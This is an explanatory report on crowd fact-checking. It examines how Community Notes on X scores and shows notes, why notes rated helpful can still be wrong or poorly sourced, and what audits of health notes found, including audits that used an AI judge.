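# Perceived helpfulness and correctness in crowd fact-checking

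## How a claim can be rated helpful and still be wrong

In crowd fact-checking, many ordinary people, rather than professional fact-checkers, judge which claims deserve trust. The largest example is Community Notes, where volunteers write short corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter), and a note goes public once enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Wikipedia's editors do related work on encyclopedia articles, researchers have given similar tasks to paid crowds in experiments, and companies that build AI systems ask people to rate answers they often cannot check. All of these methods use people's approval to estimate whether a claim is true.

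In an invented example, a post on X claims that electric buses catch fire more often than diesel ones. A volunteer attaches a note with a link to the national fire service: "False. National fire statistics show that diesel buses catch fire eleven times as often as electric buses." The note is short and confident, and the link works. But the linked page lists bus fires by year and region, not by engine type, so the figure of eleven doesn't appear there. The two kinds of bus actually catch fire at about the same rate. Most people who see the note won't know either of these facts and may well rate it helpful.

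Ratings measure *perceived helpfulness*, which is how useful raters say a claim, note or answer is, whether or not it is true. Raters are people who judge these items, usually without expert knowledge of them. *Correctness* is whether the claim is true, as judged by a standard independent of the raters. *Source support* is whether the cited source contains what the claim attributes to it. The bus note has high perceived helpfulness, but it is incorrect and its cited source does not support it.

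A formal test helps distinguish source support from correctness, which are easy to confuse. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a paper on text written by AI systems, counts a statement as attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P" followed by the statement. Nobody who had read the fire service's page would affirm "According to the fire service, diesel buses catch fire eleven times as often". The test doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The note would still lack source support if a transport ministry had published an accurate elevenfold figure somewhere else, even though it would then be correct, and it would have source support but be wrong if the fire service had printed the figure by mistake.

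*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of Community Notes on health, describes real notes that raters judged helpful even though the notes' claims had little or no meaningful connection to the cited evidence.

The definition of correctness requires a standard "independent of the raters", which a crowd system does not have built in. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, contrast two ideas of what a fact is. Professional fact-checkers treat it as something to discover by analysing evidence, while Community Notes treats it as something people with different outlooks can agree on. Agreement may closely match the truth, but testing whether it does requires evidence other than more agreement.

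### Approved or not, correct or not

A claim counts as approved once it has enough favourable ratings for the system to show or accept it. Since a claim can be approved or not, and correct or not, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Claim is correct | Claim is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters approve it** | Correct approval | Wrong approval |
| **Raters do not approve it** | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

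A *wrong approval* is an incorrect claim that raters approve, such as the bus note. A *wrong rejection* is a correct claim that raters reject or that does not get enough approval to be shown. The definition covers both cases because readers of the post don't see a true note whether forty people voted it down or only three people ever looked at it.

How often approved claims are wrong depends on both the raters and the claims they rate. Suppose a group of poor raters approves 80% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones. The table shows the results for these raters on two different pools of 1,000 claims.

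| | 10% of claims are wrong | 50% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims approved | 720 of 900 | 400 of 500 |
| Wrong approvals | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
| Total approved | 780 | 700 |
| **Share of approved claims that are wrong** | **7.7%** | **42.9%** |
| Wrong rejections | 180 | 100 |

In the cleaner pool, 90% of the claims were correct, so approving claims at random would have produced 90% accuracy. The claims that raters approved were 92.3% accurate, an improvement of only 2.3 percentage points. The raters also rejected 220 claims, 180 of which were correct.

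If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *a* the approval rate for correct claims and *b* the approval rate for wrong ones, the share of approved claims that are wrong is *bw* / (*bw* + *a*(1 − *w*)). Equivalently, approval multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by *a*/*b*. Here that ratio is 80/60, or four to three, so odds of 9 to 1 become 12 to 1 and even odds become 4 to 3. The strength of approval as evidence of correctness depends only on this ratio. Raters who approve 90% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones have a ratio of nine, and on the half-wrong pool their approved claims would be 90% accurate, the same accuracy the lottery achieves on the cleaner pool. High accuracy among approved claims therefore does not show that raters can tell true from false, since it may only reflect that most of the claims were true.

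Psychologists analyse the same four outcomes with signal detection theory, in which a wrong approval is a "false alarm" and a wrong rejection is a "miss". In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) use it to separate three reasons why people accept false claims. They may be bad at distinguishing true from false, which produces both false alarms and misses. They may have a low threshold for accepting claims in general, which produces many false alarms but few misses. Or they may apply a lower threshold to claims that suit their views. Hubeny and colleagues point out that a low threshold is not foolish in itself, since most of the information people encounter is true.

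These causes can change independently. In the experiment reported in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants sorted true from false news headlines with 72.7% accuracy when they had time and 69.6% when they were rushed. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether rushed participants became worse at telling true from false or more inclined to believe headlines in general. Their ability to discriminate fell from 1.44 to 1.17 on a scale where zero means guessing, while their general readiness to call a headline true did not change.

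This framework may not fully carry over to crowd ratings, because participants in such experiments judge whether a claim is true, while raters on X judge whether a note is helpful. A rater might doubt the elevenfold figure and still find the bus note useful for casting doubt on the post. The system can therefore approve a wrong note even if some of the raters who contributed to the approval didn't believe its claim.

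### Why raters go by cues

A rater can rate the bus note in a few seconds, but checking it means opening the link, searching a table for a figure that is missing from it, and then looking elsewhere for data on engine types. The rater does all of this work for the benefit of strangers. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) describes the incentives on Community Notes similarly: volunteers can skip any note that looks like hard work, plenty of other experienced raters could do it instead, and nobody gains pay or status by taking on difficult cases. X does keep a score for each rater, but according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), that score rises when a rating matches the note's final status, so a rater can raise it by correctly guessing what everybody else will think.

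Some volunteers will stay away because of the effort of checking, and their absence leads to wrong rejections. Wack and colleagues studied about 2,250 posts on vaccines and asked 382 survey participants how hard the claims would be to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to get a public note. The data are observational, and the researchers interpret the pattern as reluctance to make an effort.

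Other volunteers will rate anyway and go by cues. A cue is a feature that a rater can see without checking anything, such as a note's tone, its length, whether it has a link, or whether it agrees with what the rater already believes. People who have researched a claim tend to cite sources, so a link is some evidence of correctness. If 80% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones carry a reputable link, a rater who approves only claims with such a link will reproduce the example above without reading the claims. Once writers learn that links win approval and add them to everything, correct and wrong claims will carry links equally often, and approval will no longer help distinguish them.

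Agreement with the rater's own beliefs differs from the other cues because it varies from one rater to the next. It corresponds to the lower threshold for congenial claims that Hubeny and colleagues describe. Augenstein and colleagues, reviewing research on paid crowdworkers, report that these workers generally overestimate how true claims are, are overconfident in their ability to judge, and let their opinion of the person making a claim affect their verdict.

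People seldom follow links, which makes links a much weaker cue than they could be. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) logged a month of reading on the English Wikipedia and found that readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that readers were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it contained. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. When a Google results page carried an AI-written summary, users clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits, according to PPC Land's report on the study, *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*.

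People whose task is to rate answers might take more care than readers and searchers, who have no duty to check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants put questions to a chatbot and scored each answer for trustworthiness. Of the 1,976 answers with at least one citation, participants checked a citation in 193, just under 10%. Even that figure overstates how much they checked, because the study counted moving the mouse over a citation to show its web address as checking.

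### What a study has to measure

To show that perceived helpfulness and correctness diverge, a study needs both ratings and an independent judgement of truth for the same items. The usual method is an audit, in which experts or another independent judge check a sample of rated items. Many audits sample only approved items, which is enough to estimate the share of approvals that are wrong (7.7% or 42.9% in the example). To judge whether the raters were any good, the auditor has to sample rejected items as well, because *a* and *b* both depend on them.

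Auditors also make mistakes, and these distort the measured error rate most when wrong claims are rare. Suppose an auditor classifies 95% of claims correctly and checks the 780 approved claims from the cleaner pool. The auditor will catch 57 of the 60 wrong claims but will also mark 36 of the 720 correct ones as wrong. The measured error rate will then be 93 out of 780, or 11.9%, when the true rate is 7.7%. A modest rate of apparent errors among approved claims may therefore reflect the auditor's mistakes as much as the crowd's.

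If the auditor also wants to know whether the sources support a note, that needs a separate question. The evaluation form in *GitSearch* (2026), a paper on generating notes automatically, is a good example. Evaluators say whether the information is factually correct, whether the sources exist, whether they directly support the note and whether they are credible, and they judge helpfulness in another part of the form. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which concerns human oversight of AI, also gives raters separate labels for "Unsupported" and "Inaccurate". In *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset of notes and the reasons for their ratings, incorrect information has its own label, but a misrepresented source gets the same labels as one that is merely not credible. With such data, it would be hard to identify a problem like the bus note's, which links to a respectable page that doesn't contain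 the figure.

Showing that a particular cue causes helpfulness ratings to diverge from correctness requires an experiment. Suppose an audit finds that wrong notes with links receive more approval than wrong notes without them. The links may have persuaded the raters, or the writers who add links may also write more clearly. To separate these explanations, a researcher must randomly assign people to see the same claim with or without the cue.

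Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search and randomly added or withheld display features, which did not change an answer's accuracy. Reference links raised trust on average, and invalid or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones. By topic, the increase was significant for only three of the nine search questions. The researchers also displayed a made-up percentage of users who had found the answer helpful. High percentages produced more trust than low ones, so a visible helpfulness rating itself influences trust.

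Ding and colleagues also randomised citations, with a somewhat different result. Participants trusted random citations less than valid ones, most likely because the random ones were easier to recognise as wrong than an invented reference on the right subject, which looks fine until somebody clicks it. The random web addresses came from other participants' questions, so a glance could reveal that the subject was wrong.

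Tone is harder to isolate, because rewriting a claim to sound more confident can change what it asserts. In the experiments behind *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed AI models to answer more or less assertively, which also changed the content of the answers. They therefore compared crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels on the same answers, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues kept the reasoning constant and changed only marker words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of their 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement, with the tone assigned at random and independently of any error planted in the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.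 Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust barely changed with tone, so researchers who collected only those ratings would have concluded that tone made no difference.

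## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

A note on X starts as a proposal that ordinary readers cannot see. A contributor picks a post, says why it may be misleading, writes a short explanation and normally links to a source. Other contributors then answer one question, "Is this note helpful?", with yes, somewhat or no, and can tick reasons for their answer.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter staff introduced the scoring algorithm, reproduces the rating form. A rater who finds a note helpful can say that it cites high-quality sources, is easy to understand, addresses the post's claim directly, provides important context or uses neutral language, but there is no box for saying that the note is true. The form covers accuracy only in its reasons for rejecting a note, which include "Incorrect information" and "Sources do not support note".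 The second of these would fit the bus note, but only a rater who had opened the link would know to tick it.

A note needs at least five ratings before it can leave its starting status, "Needs More Ratings". If its score is high enough, it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful", and X shows it to everyone under the post. A note with a very low score becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes with scores in between stay at "Needs More Ratings" however many ratings they have, so the label often means that raters disagree. New ratings can change a note's status.

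Twitter began testing the system, under the name Birdwatch, on 25 January 2021. In the early version, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. Twitter later replaced that rule with the present algorithm, opened the notes to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December, and changed the name to Community Notes. YouTube began piloting similar features in June 2024, according to *The trust consensus paradox*, by the research organisation ISD, and TikTok introduced Footnotes in 2025 to supplement its professional fact-checking. Meta instead ended its US fact-checking programme. It first built its system on X's open-source code and now calculates its own "Helpful Consensus" score (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, lists the United States as the only full launch, with tests in 16 Latin American countries.

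People still rate the notes on X, but they no longer write all of them. Indicator found in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

### Why approval has to cross camps

Under the 84% rule, a large or well-organised group could get its own notes shown by voting for them. The designers wanted notes that people with different politics would accept, and they had reason to think professional fact-checks did not meet that standard. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. A note that people from both sides have already accepted should be harder to dismiss as partisan.

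The designers also did not want the company to decide what is true. X says notes do not represent its viewpoint and its staff cannot edit them, and Meta says it should not be among the "arbiters of truth". *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) makes the free-speech argument that anyone with the power to regulate speech is likely to bend to government or private interests, and that leaving the decision to users collectively gives no single authority that power.

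These are good reasons to care who decides, but they would hold even if the crowd were no better than a company at telling true from false. Wojcik and colleagues warn that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, and they acknowledge that the system does not guarantee that notes meet a minimum level of accuracy.

### The scoring model

A *bridging algorithm* is a scoring rule that favours notes approved by raters who usually disagree. X doesn't need to ask raters about their politics, because it can infer who usually disagrees from past ratings. Imagine a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and most cells are empty because nobody rates more than a small fraction of the notes. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a technique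 that recommender systems also use, to find a few numbers for each rater and note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- **μ** is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is the leniency of this rater, which is high for somebody who likes nearly everything.
- **f_u** is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single scale that runs from negative to positive.
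- **f_n** is the note's position on the same scale. The product f_u·f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways.
- **i_n** is the note's *intercept*, the approval that remains after the other terms have accounted for what they can.

The intercept serves as the helpfulness score because the model's other terms account for how generous raters are in general, how generous the individual rater is, and how well the note suits that rater's side. The intercept measures how much higher the note is rated than those factors predict. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown publicly, and a note with an intercept of −0.08 or less was labeled "Not Helpful".

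In practice the viewpoint scale is mostly political, though nothing in the formula requires it to be. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared 135 million ratings with political ideology data from 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main polarising divide.

### A toy case with two camps

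Suppose raters belong to two camps, one with f_u = +1 and the other with f_u = −1. Let μ be 0.3 and let every rater be equally lenient, so that i_u is 0. A correct note about a politician's false claim gets an average rating of 1.0 from the politician's opponents and 0.2 from supporters. The bus note, whose link hardly anyone opens, gets an average of 0.9 from each camp.

For the correct note, the model has to satisfy two equations:

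1.0 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n

0.2 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n

Adding them gives i_n = 0.3, and subtracting them gives f_n = 0.4. The same steps for the bus note give i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0.

| | Opponents | Supporters | f_n | i_n | Shown at a threshold of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct note on the politician | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Wrong note on buses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |

The intercept in this example is the average of the two camps' averages, minus μ, so the size of the camps makes no difference. If 90 opponents and 10 supporters had rated the correct note, 92% of its ratings would have been favourable, enough to pass under the old 84% rule, but its intercept would still have been 0.3. Ignoring camp size is useful protection when the larger camp is wrong, but here it works against a correct note.

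The real algorithm adds *regularisation*, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03). Suppose that only the opponents rate a note and all of them call it helpful, so their ratings exceed μ by 0.7. We can't tell from these ratings whether the note is good or merely suits that camp, because any split of the 0.7 between i_n and f_n would fit. With the unequal penalties, the split with the smallest total penalty gives f_n five times as much as i_n, so the intercept comes to no more than about 0.12, far below the threshold. Wojcik and colleagues chose this setting because they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones.

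So bridging removes errors that only one camp makes, but errors that both camps make remain in the intercept. The poor raters in the earlier example approved 80% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones. If each camp as a whole judged notes that badly, and their mistakes were unrelated, both camps would approve 64% of correct notes and 36% of wrong ones. In a pool where half the notes are wrong, requiring both camps to approve would lower the share of approved notes that are wrong from 42.9% to 36%, but it would also raise the share of correct notes rejected from 20% to 36%. If both camps instead relied on the same cue, such as a working link, they would approve the same notes, and requiring the second camp's approval would change nothing. Politics is likely to cause unrelated or even opposite mistakes, while unwillingness to click on links probably causes mistakes that both camps share.

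### Filters around the score

X has added rules to the basic score. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, worked with the code that X published in June 2025. They report that the basic condition for showing a note is an intercept above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The viewpoint limit excludes notes that lean heavily to one side. The correct note in the toy case would meet the viewpoint condition but fail the intercept condition.

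According to documentation that X updated in March 2025, a note that reaches the threshold waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before it can appear. If a separate statistical model predicts that the note will lose its status, X can hold it back for up to 180 minutes, but the matrix factorisation still determines the outcome. To speed up rejection, X also marks a note "Not Helpful" if at least three raters on each side of the viewpoint scale have rated it, the average rating on each side is 0.4 or lower, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or lower.

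The algorithm also filters raters. It scores all the notes once, checks how often each person's early ratings matched the provisional results, and then scores the notes again without the raters who matched too rarely. The minimum is 0.66, according to X's *Contributor scores* page, so about two-thirds of those early ratings have to match. In the data that Wojcik and colleagues used, this filter and a similar one on note writers removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

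The filter is meant to keep out careless and malicious raters, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose a rater is one of the few who open every link. Four of the ten notes that count towards this rater's score are popular but wrong, like the bus note, and the rater rejects them. Even if the other six ratings match the provisional results, the score is only 0.60, and the algorithm will discard this rater's ratings.

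Some of these details may have changed. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate ratings, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

### What the designers measured

Wojcik and colleagues wanted the algorithm to select notes that were both "subjectively helpful" and "objectively informative". They tested this by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. Some respondents saw only a potentially misleading post, others saw the post with its note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A separate group said whether the note was helpful.

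In the largest survey, in April 2022, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who did not. About 64% found the notes helpful, including 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. An earlier survey compared the new algorithm with the old 84% rule. Notes that the new algorithm selected reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old rule, and Republicans in particular found them more helpful, by about ten percentage points. But the estimate for the new algorithm came from a much smaller sample, and the April survey did not repeat the comparison. In a later experiment on Twitter, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

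Wojcik and colleagues count a note as informative if it makes readers less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post, which is a measure of persuasion. The bus note would do well on this measure because readers would stop believing the post, even if they came to believe the note's false figure instead.

The comparison with professional fact-checkers has the same limit. Wojcik and colleagues report that the notes changed beliefs about as much as journalists' fact-checks had in other large studies, but they did not ask fact-checkers whether the notes were correct. They had also removed some errors to avoid misinforming the people taking the survey. For the April survey, they discarded three of the 103 notes with intercepts of 0.3 or higher because they contained factual errors on matters of broad public interest. Since 0.3 is below the threshold for going public, we can't tell from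 the paper whether those three notes would have appeared on Twitter. They do show that a note could score well with both camps, at least by the standards of the pilot, and still be wrong. Estimating how often that happens requires an accuracy audit.

### Simulated raters

Nobody knows exactly how helpful each real note is or how biased each rater is, so Truong and colleagues simulated both notes and raters. They created 20,000 notes, each with a known helpfulness and bias, and 10,750 raters, each with their own leniency and bias. The simulated raters produced about 1.8 million ratings, in a pattern that matched the real data. The researchers then ran X's algorithm on these ratings so they could compare the notes it published with the notes that deserved to be published.

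They report two main error rates. The *suppression rate* is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the *pollution rate* is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In a small test where every rater rated every note, the rates were 1.3% and 7.0%. With realistically incomplete ratings, both rose to roughly 30–40%, even though the raters were honest and not polarised. Suppression exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency, and pollution approached 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarised.

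These figures make the algorithm look worse than it is in one respect. In the version with honest, unpolarised raters, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. Many of the unhelpful notes that were published must therefore have fallen just short of the threshold.

Deliberate sabotage did much more damage. Truong and colleagues added "bad raters" who recognised helpful notes and voted them down. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter on raters failed because the bad raters were numerous enough to change the provisional results, so their votes no longer looked unusual. When they attacked only notes with one political slant, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note on that side, and notes on the other side were largely unaffected.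 Polarisation and a habit of rating mostly one side's notes could lower the share needed to about 5%.

It is hard to say how realistic this is. X's June 2025 data contain about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be some 138,000 people, all voting dishonestly every time. But Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran the production algorithm on real ratings and found that a note's visibility often depends on a few dozen very active raters. A campaign that recruited such raters might need far fewer members. The simulations did not test a defence X has announced against coordination, which checks for notes that score much lower among randomly sampled raters.

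The simulations also have no variable for truth. A note counts as helpful if its true intercept is above 0.4, meaning honest raters would tend to approve it whatever their viewpoint. The bus note meets that definition, so publishing it would count as a success. The error rates that Truong and colleagues report measure how well the algorithm recovers honest raters' opinion and don't include any mistakes in that opinion.

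## How accurate the approved notes on health are

Two audits of health notes reported very different error rates. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024, JAMA) found one inaccurate note in a sample of 205 about COVID-19 vaccines. *Beyond the Crowd* found that about a quarter of approved health notes cited irrelevant sources or misrepresented relevant ones. Both results could be right, because the JAMA audit measured whether notes were correct, while *Beyond the Crowd* measured whether their sources supported them.

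### One inaccurate note in 205

For the JAMA audit, researchers collected notes from 12 December 2022 to 12 December 2023. Of 45,783 notes, 657 dealt with COVID-19 vaccination, according to UC San Diego's Qualcomm Institute in *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. The researchers drew a random sample of 205, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to the health news service CIDRAP in *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

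The reviewers rated 200 notes (97.5%) entirely accurate, four (2%) partially accurate and one (0.5%) inaccurate. "Partially accurate" meant that a note dealt with a conclusion scientists still debate, so those four notes did not necessarily contain errors.

One error in 205 is a rate of 0.5%, but another sample of the same size could easily have contained none or three. To find the highest error rate that fits the result, we can look for the rate *p* at which a sample of 205 would contain one error or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

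(1 − p)^205 + 205p(1 − p)^204 = 0.025

The solution puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 2.7%, and a similar calculation puts the lower end at about 0.01%. Counting the four partially accurate notes as errors would raise the error rate to 2.4% and the upper end to about 5.6%.

This interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewers. Before they settled their differences, the reviewers agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes. That is only slightly more than the 95% or so expected from two reviewers who each called 97.5% of notes accurate and picked the exceptions at random. They disagreed on about eight notes, more than the five finally rated less than fully accurate, so the final count of errors depended on how they resolved those disagreements.

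It is also unclear whether raters had approved all 205 notes. UC San Diego's Qualcomm Institute describes the sampled notes as "attached to posts", and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the researchers found 657 notes "appended" to posts. Both descriptions suggest that readers could see the notes, which on X would mean raters had approved them. But two of the researchers, Allen and Ayers, write in *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success* that they "analyzed all notes related to COVID-19 vaccines", and none of these accounts mentions selecting notes by approval status.

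The sample probably consisted of approved notes, as the size of the pool also suggests. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) counted 3,133,544 notes in X's public data from January 2021 to October 2026, an average of about 550,000 a year. The JAMA researchers started from 45,783 notes, which seems closer to the number X showed in a year than to the number people wrote, even allowing for slower growth at the start. If the sample was not limited to approved notes, we can learn much less about approval from the result, because raters approve only about a tenth of health notes. A sample of 205 would then include about 20 approved notes, and even if none of those 20 contained an error, the true error rate could be as high as 17%.

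Allen and Ayers attribute the high accuracy partly to contributors choosing to correct posts with clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines carry 5G chips for mind control. About half of the sampled notes concerned side effects that people blamed on vaccines, and 37% concerned conspiracy theories. A note saying that vaccines do not contain chips is accurate whether or not raters approve it. As in the earlier example with few wrong claims, the accuracy of the approved notes may come more from the writers than from the raters. We can't separate the two effects without a comparison group of rejected notes.

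The posts in the sample also averaged more than a million views each. Notes on widely viewed posts probably attract more raters, including some who know the subject, so they may be more accurate than notes on posts that few people see.

The reviewers also graded the notes' sources, rating 49% of notes as citing highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% as citing moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets, and 7% as citing blogs, tabloids and other weak sources. These grades depend on the kind of publication, so a note that links to a peer-reviewed study gets the top grade even if the study is unrelated to the note's claim.

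### Checking notes against their own sources

*Beyond the Crowd* compared notes with their sources. The researchers collected English-language notes up to 4 August 2025 and kept 30,791 that addressed health claims in the text of a post. Raters had reached a verdict on only 3,713 of these, approving 2,971 and rejecting 742. Of the rejected notes, 634 still had valid links, so the researchers sampled 634 approved notes to match. The resulting collection, HealthNotes, covers health in general, including diseases, drugs, diets, supplements and public-health policy as well as vaccines.

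OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 then judged each note in stages, with a passage from each cited source in front of it. For relevance, it had to say whether at least one passage helped a reader understand or evaluate the post's claim. If so, it went on to what the researchers call correctness, and had to say whether the note distorted any of the passages. One distortion was enough to fail the note. Notes that passed went to a smaller model, HealthJudge, which predicted whether people would find them helpful. The share of notes that pass all three stages is

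P(R, C, H) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(H | R, C)

where R, C and H stand for passing relevance, correctness and helpfulness, and P(C | R) is the share that pass correctness among the notes that have already passed relevance.

"Correctness" here means source support, since GPT-4.1 compared the notes with their sources and not with the facts. The helpfulness stage does not provide an independent standard at all, because the researchers trained HealthJudge on the raters' own verdicts. The results of the other two stages are more informative:

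| | Approved notes | Rejected notes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed relevance | 68 (10.7%) | 181 (28.5%) |
| Passed relevance, failed correctness | 89 (14.0%) | 172 (27.1%) |
| Passed both | 477 (75.2%) | 281 (44.3%) |
| **Total** | **634** | **634** |

In their discussion, the researchers say that 11.7% of approved notes failed on relevance, but the figures in their results table give 10.7%. In the table, 566 approved notes (89.27%) passed relevance, which leaves 68 that failed. Of those 566, 477 passed both stages, leaving 89, which is exactly the number of relevant but "incorrect" notes that the researchers went on to examine by hand, so the 11.7% is almost certainly a slip.

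Two human experts identified three causes of the 89 failures. Some notes made claims that their sources did not support, as the bus note does. Others distorted a source or used it selectively. The rest drew a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed, as a note would if it applied the results of a trial in people over 65 to everyone.

Approved notes did much better than rejected ones, so approval is some evidence that a note's sources support it. But the comparison makes raters look more discerning than they were, because HealthNotes contains equal numbers of approved and rejected notes, while raters actually approved four times as many as they rejected. If the 634 approved notes are typical of all 2,971, raters approved about 89% of the notes that passed both source checks and 68% of those that failed one. That is a ratio of 1.3, about the same as for the poor raters in the earlier example.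 This calculation leaves out the 88% of notes that never got a verdict.

### How reliable GPT-4.1 was as a judge

Software cut each web page into passages of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) and gave GPT-4.1 only the passage most similar to the post. If the support for a note's claim was in another part of the page, GPT-4.1 could not distinguish that note from one whose source did not support it.

Another result in *Beyond the Crowd* suggests that missing passages are a bigger concern than general harshness in GPT-4.1's judging. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new notes from the same passages that GPT-4.1 used for judging. Of the 566 notes with relevant sources, 562 passed the correctness stage, so GPT-4.1 seldom failed notes that stuck to the passages it was given. The human writers, by contrast, could use the whole page and did not know which 400 words the software would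 pick.

Even a modest number of these mistakes could account for most of the failed notes. If GPT-4.1 caught every real distortion but also failed one faithful note in ten because it lacked the right passage, then 53 of the 89 approved notes that failed correctness would be false alarms and only 36 would be real distortions. The two experts who examined the 89 notes might have caught some false alarms, but they assigned every note to one of three kinds of error and had no category for notes that GPT-4.1 had wrongly failed.

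The number of links also affected the results. Approved notes had about 2.1 links each, and rejected notes about 1.4. Extra links make it easier for a note to pass the relevance check, which requires only one useful passage, and harder to pass the correctness check, which a note fails if it contains one distortion.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1's judgments with what they call a "sanity check", in which three graduate students reviewed 100 of its relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions. At least two of the three students endorsed each of the relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions. However, the students saw GPT-4.1's decisions and reasoning and said whether these were acceptable, rather than labeling the notes themselves. They also saw only the passages GPT-4.1 had seen, so they could not have noticed support elsewhere on the page.

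*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives an idea of how much seeing the reasoning may have influenced the students' judgments. It reused the relevance and correctness stages on a newer set of health notes and added a GPT-4.1 judge that picks the better of two notes. When people could see this judge's reasoning, they accepted 98% of its choices. When they chose without seeing its answer, their majority agreed with it 91% of the time. This blind test did not cover the relevance and correctness stages, so their true error rate remains unknown.

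### Did fluent writing win the raters over?

Because raters approved some poorly sourced notes, *Beyond the Crowd* concludes that voters "often reward stylistic fluency over factual rigor". The study did not test this explanation. It did not measure fluency or show raters the same claim in polished and clumsy versions. Raters may instead have trusted the website without opening the link, or known from elsewhere that the claim was true.

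Approved notes had a much higher pass rate than rejected ones, which also counts against the view that raters care only about style. If that view were right, we would expect a smaller gap, unless contributors who write well also take more care with their sources.

The best evidence in the paper for something like a fluency effect comes from HealthJudge, a model given the text of the post and the note but no links. It predicted the raters' verdicts on 1,000 unseen pairs with 81% accuracy, averaged over approved and rejected notes, where guessing would give 50%. Raters' verdicts therefore depend heavily on features visible in the wording, or at least correlate with them. HealthJudge also predicted rejection for 246 of the 281 rejected notes that had passed both source checks, which suggests that raters rejected most of these for reasons unrelated to how faithfully the notes used their sources.

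But a note's wording shows much more than fluency. Raters can also see from the text that a note misses the point of the post, is argumentative or makes an implausible claim, and these are good reasons to reject it. *GitSearch* repeats the idea that approval can reflect stylistic fluency, but it relies on earlier papers and does not test the idea.

### A note that may be true although its link does not support it

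A note can fail a source check without being false, as the researchers' example of bad sourcing shows. A post on X said that the American Heart Association had warned that 90% of vaccinated people now had an irreversible heart condition because of COVID-19 vaccines. The association had issued no such warning. Raters approved a note that linked to a press release on the association's website, but the release was about how obesity, diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease affect one another, and it did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. GPT-4.1 classified the source as irrelevant and failed the note, which the researchers describe as "mislabeled" by the raters.

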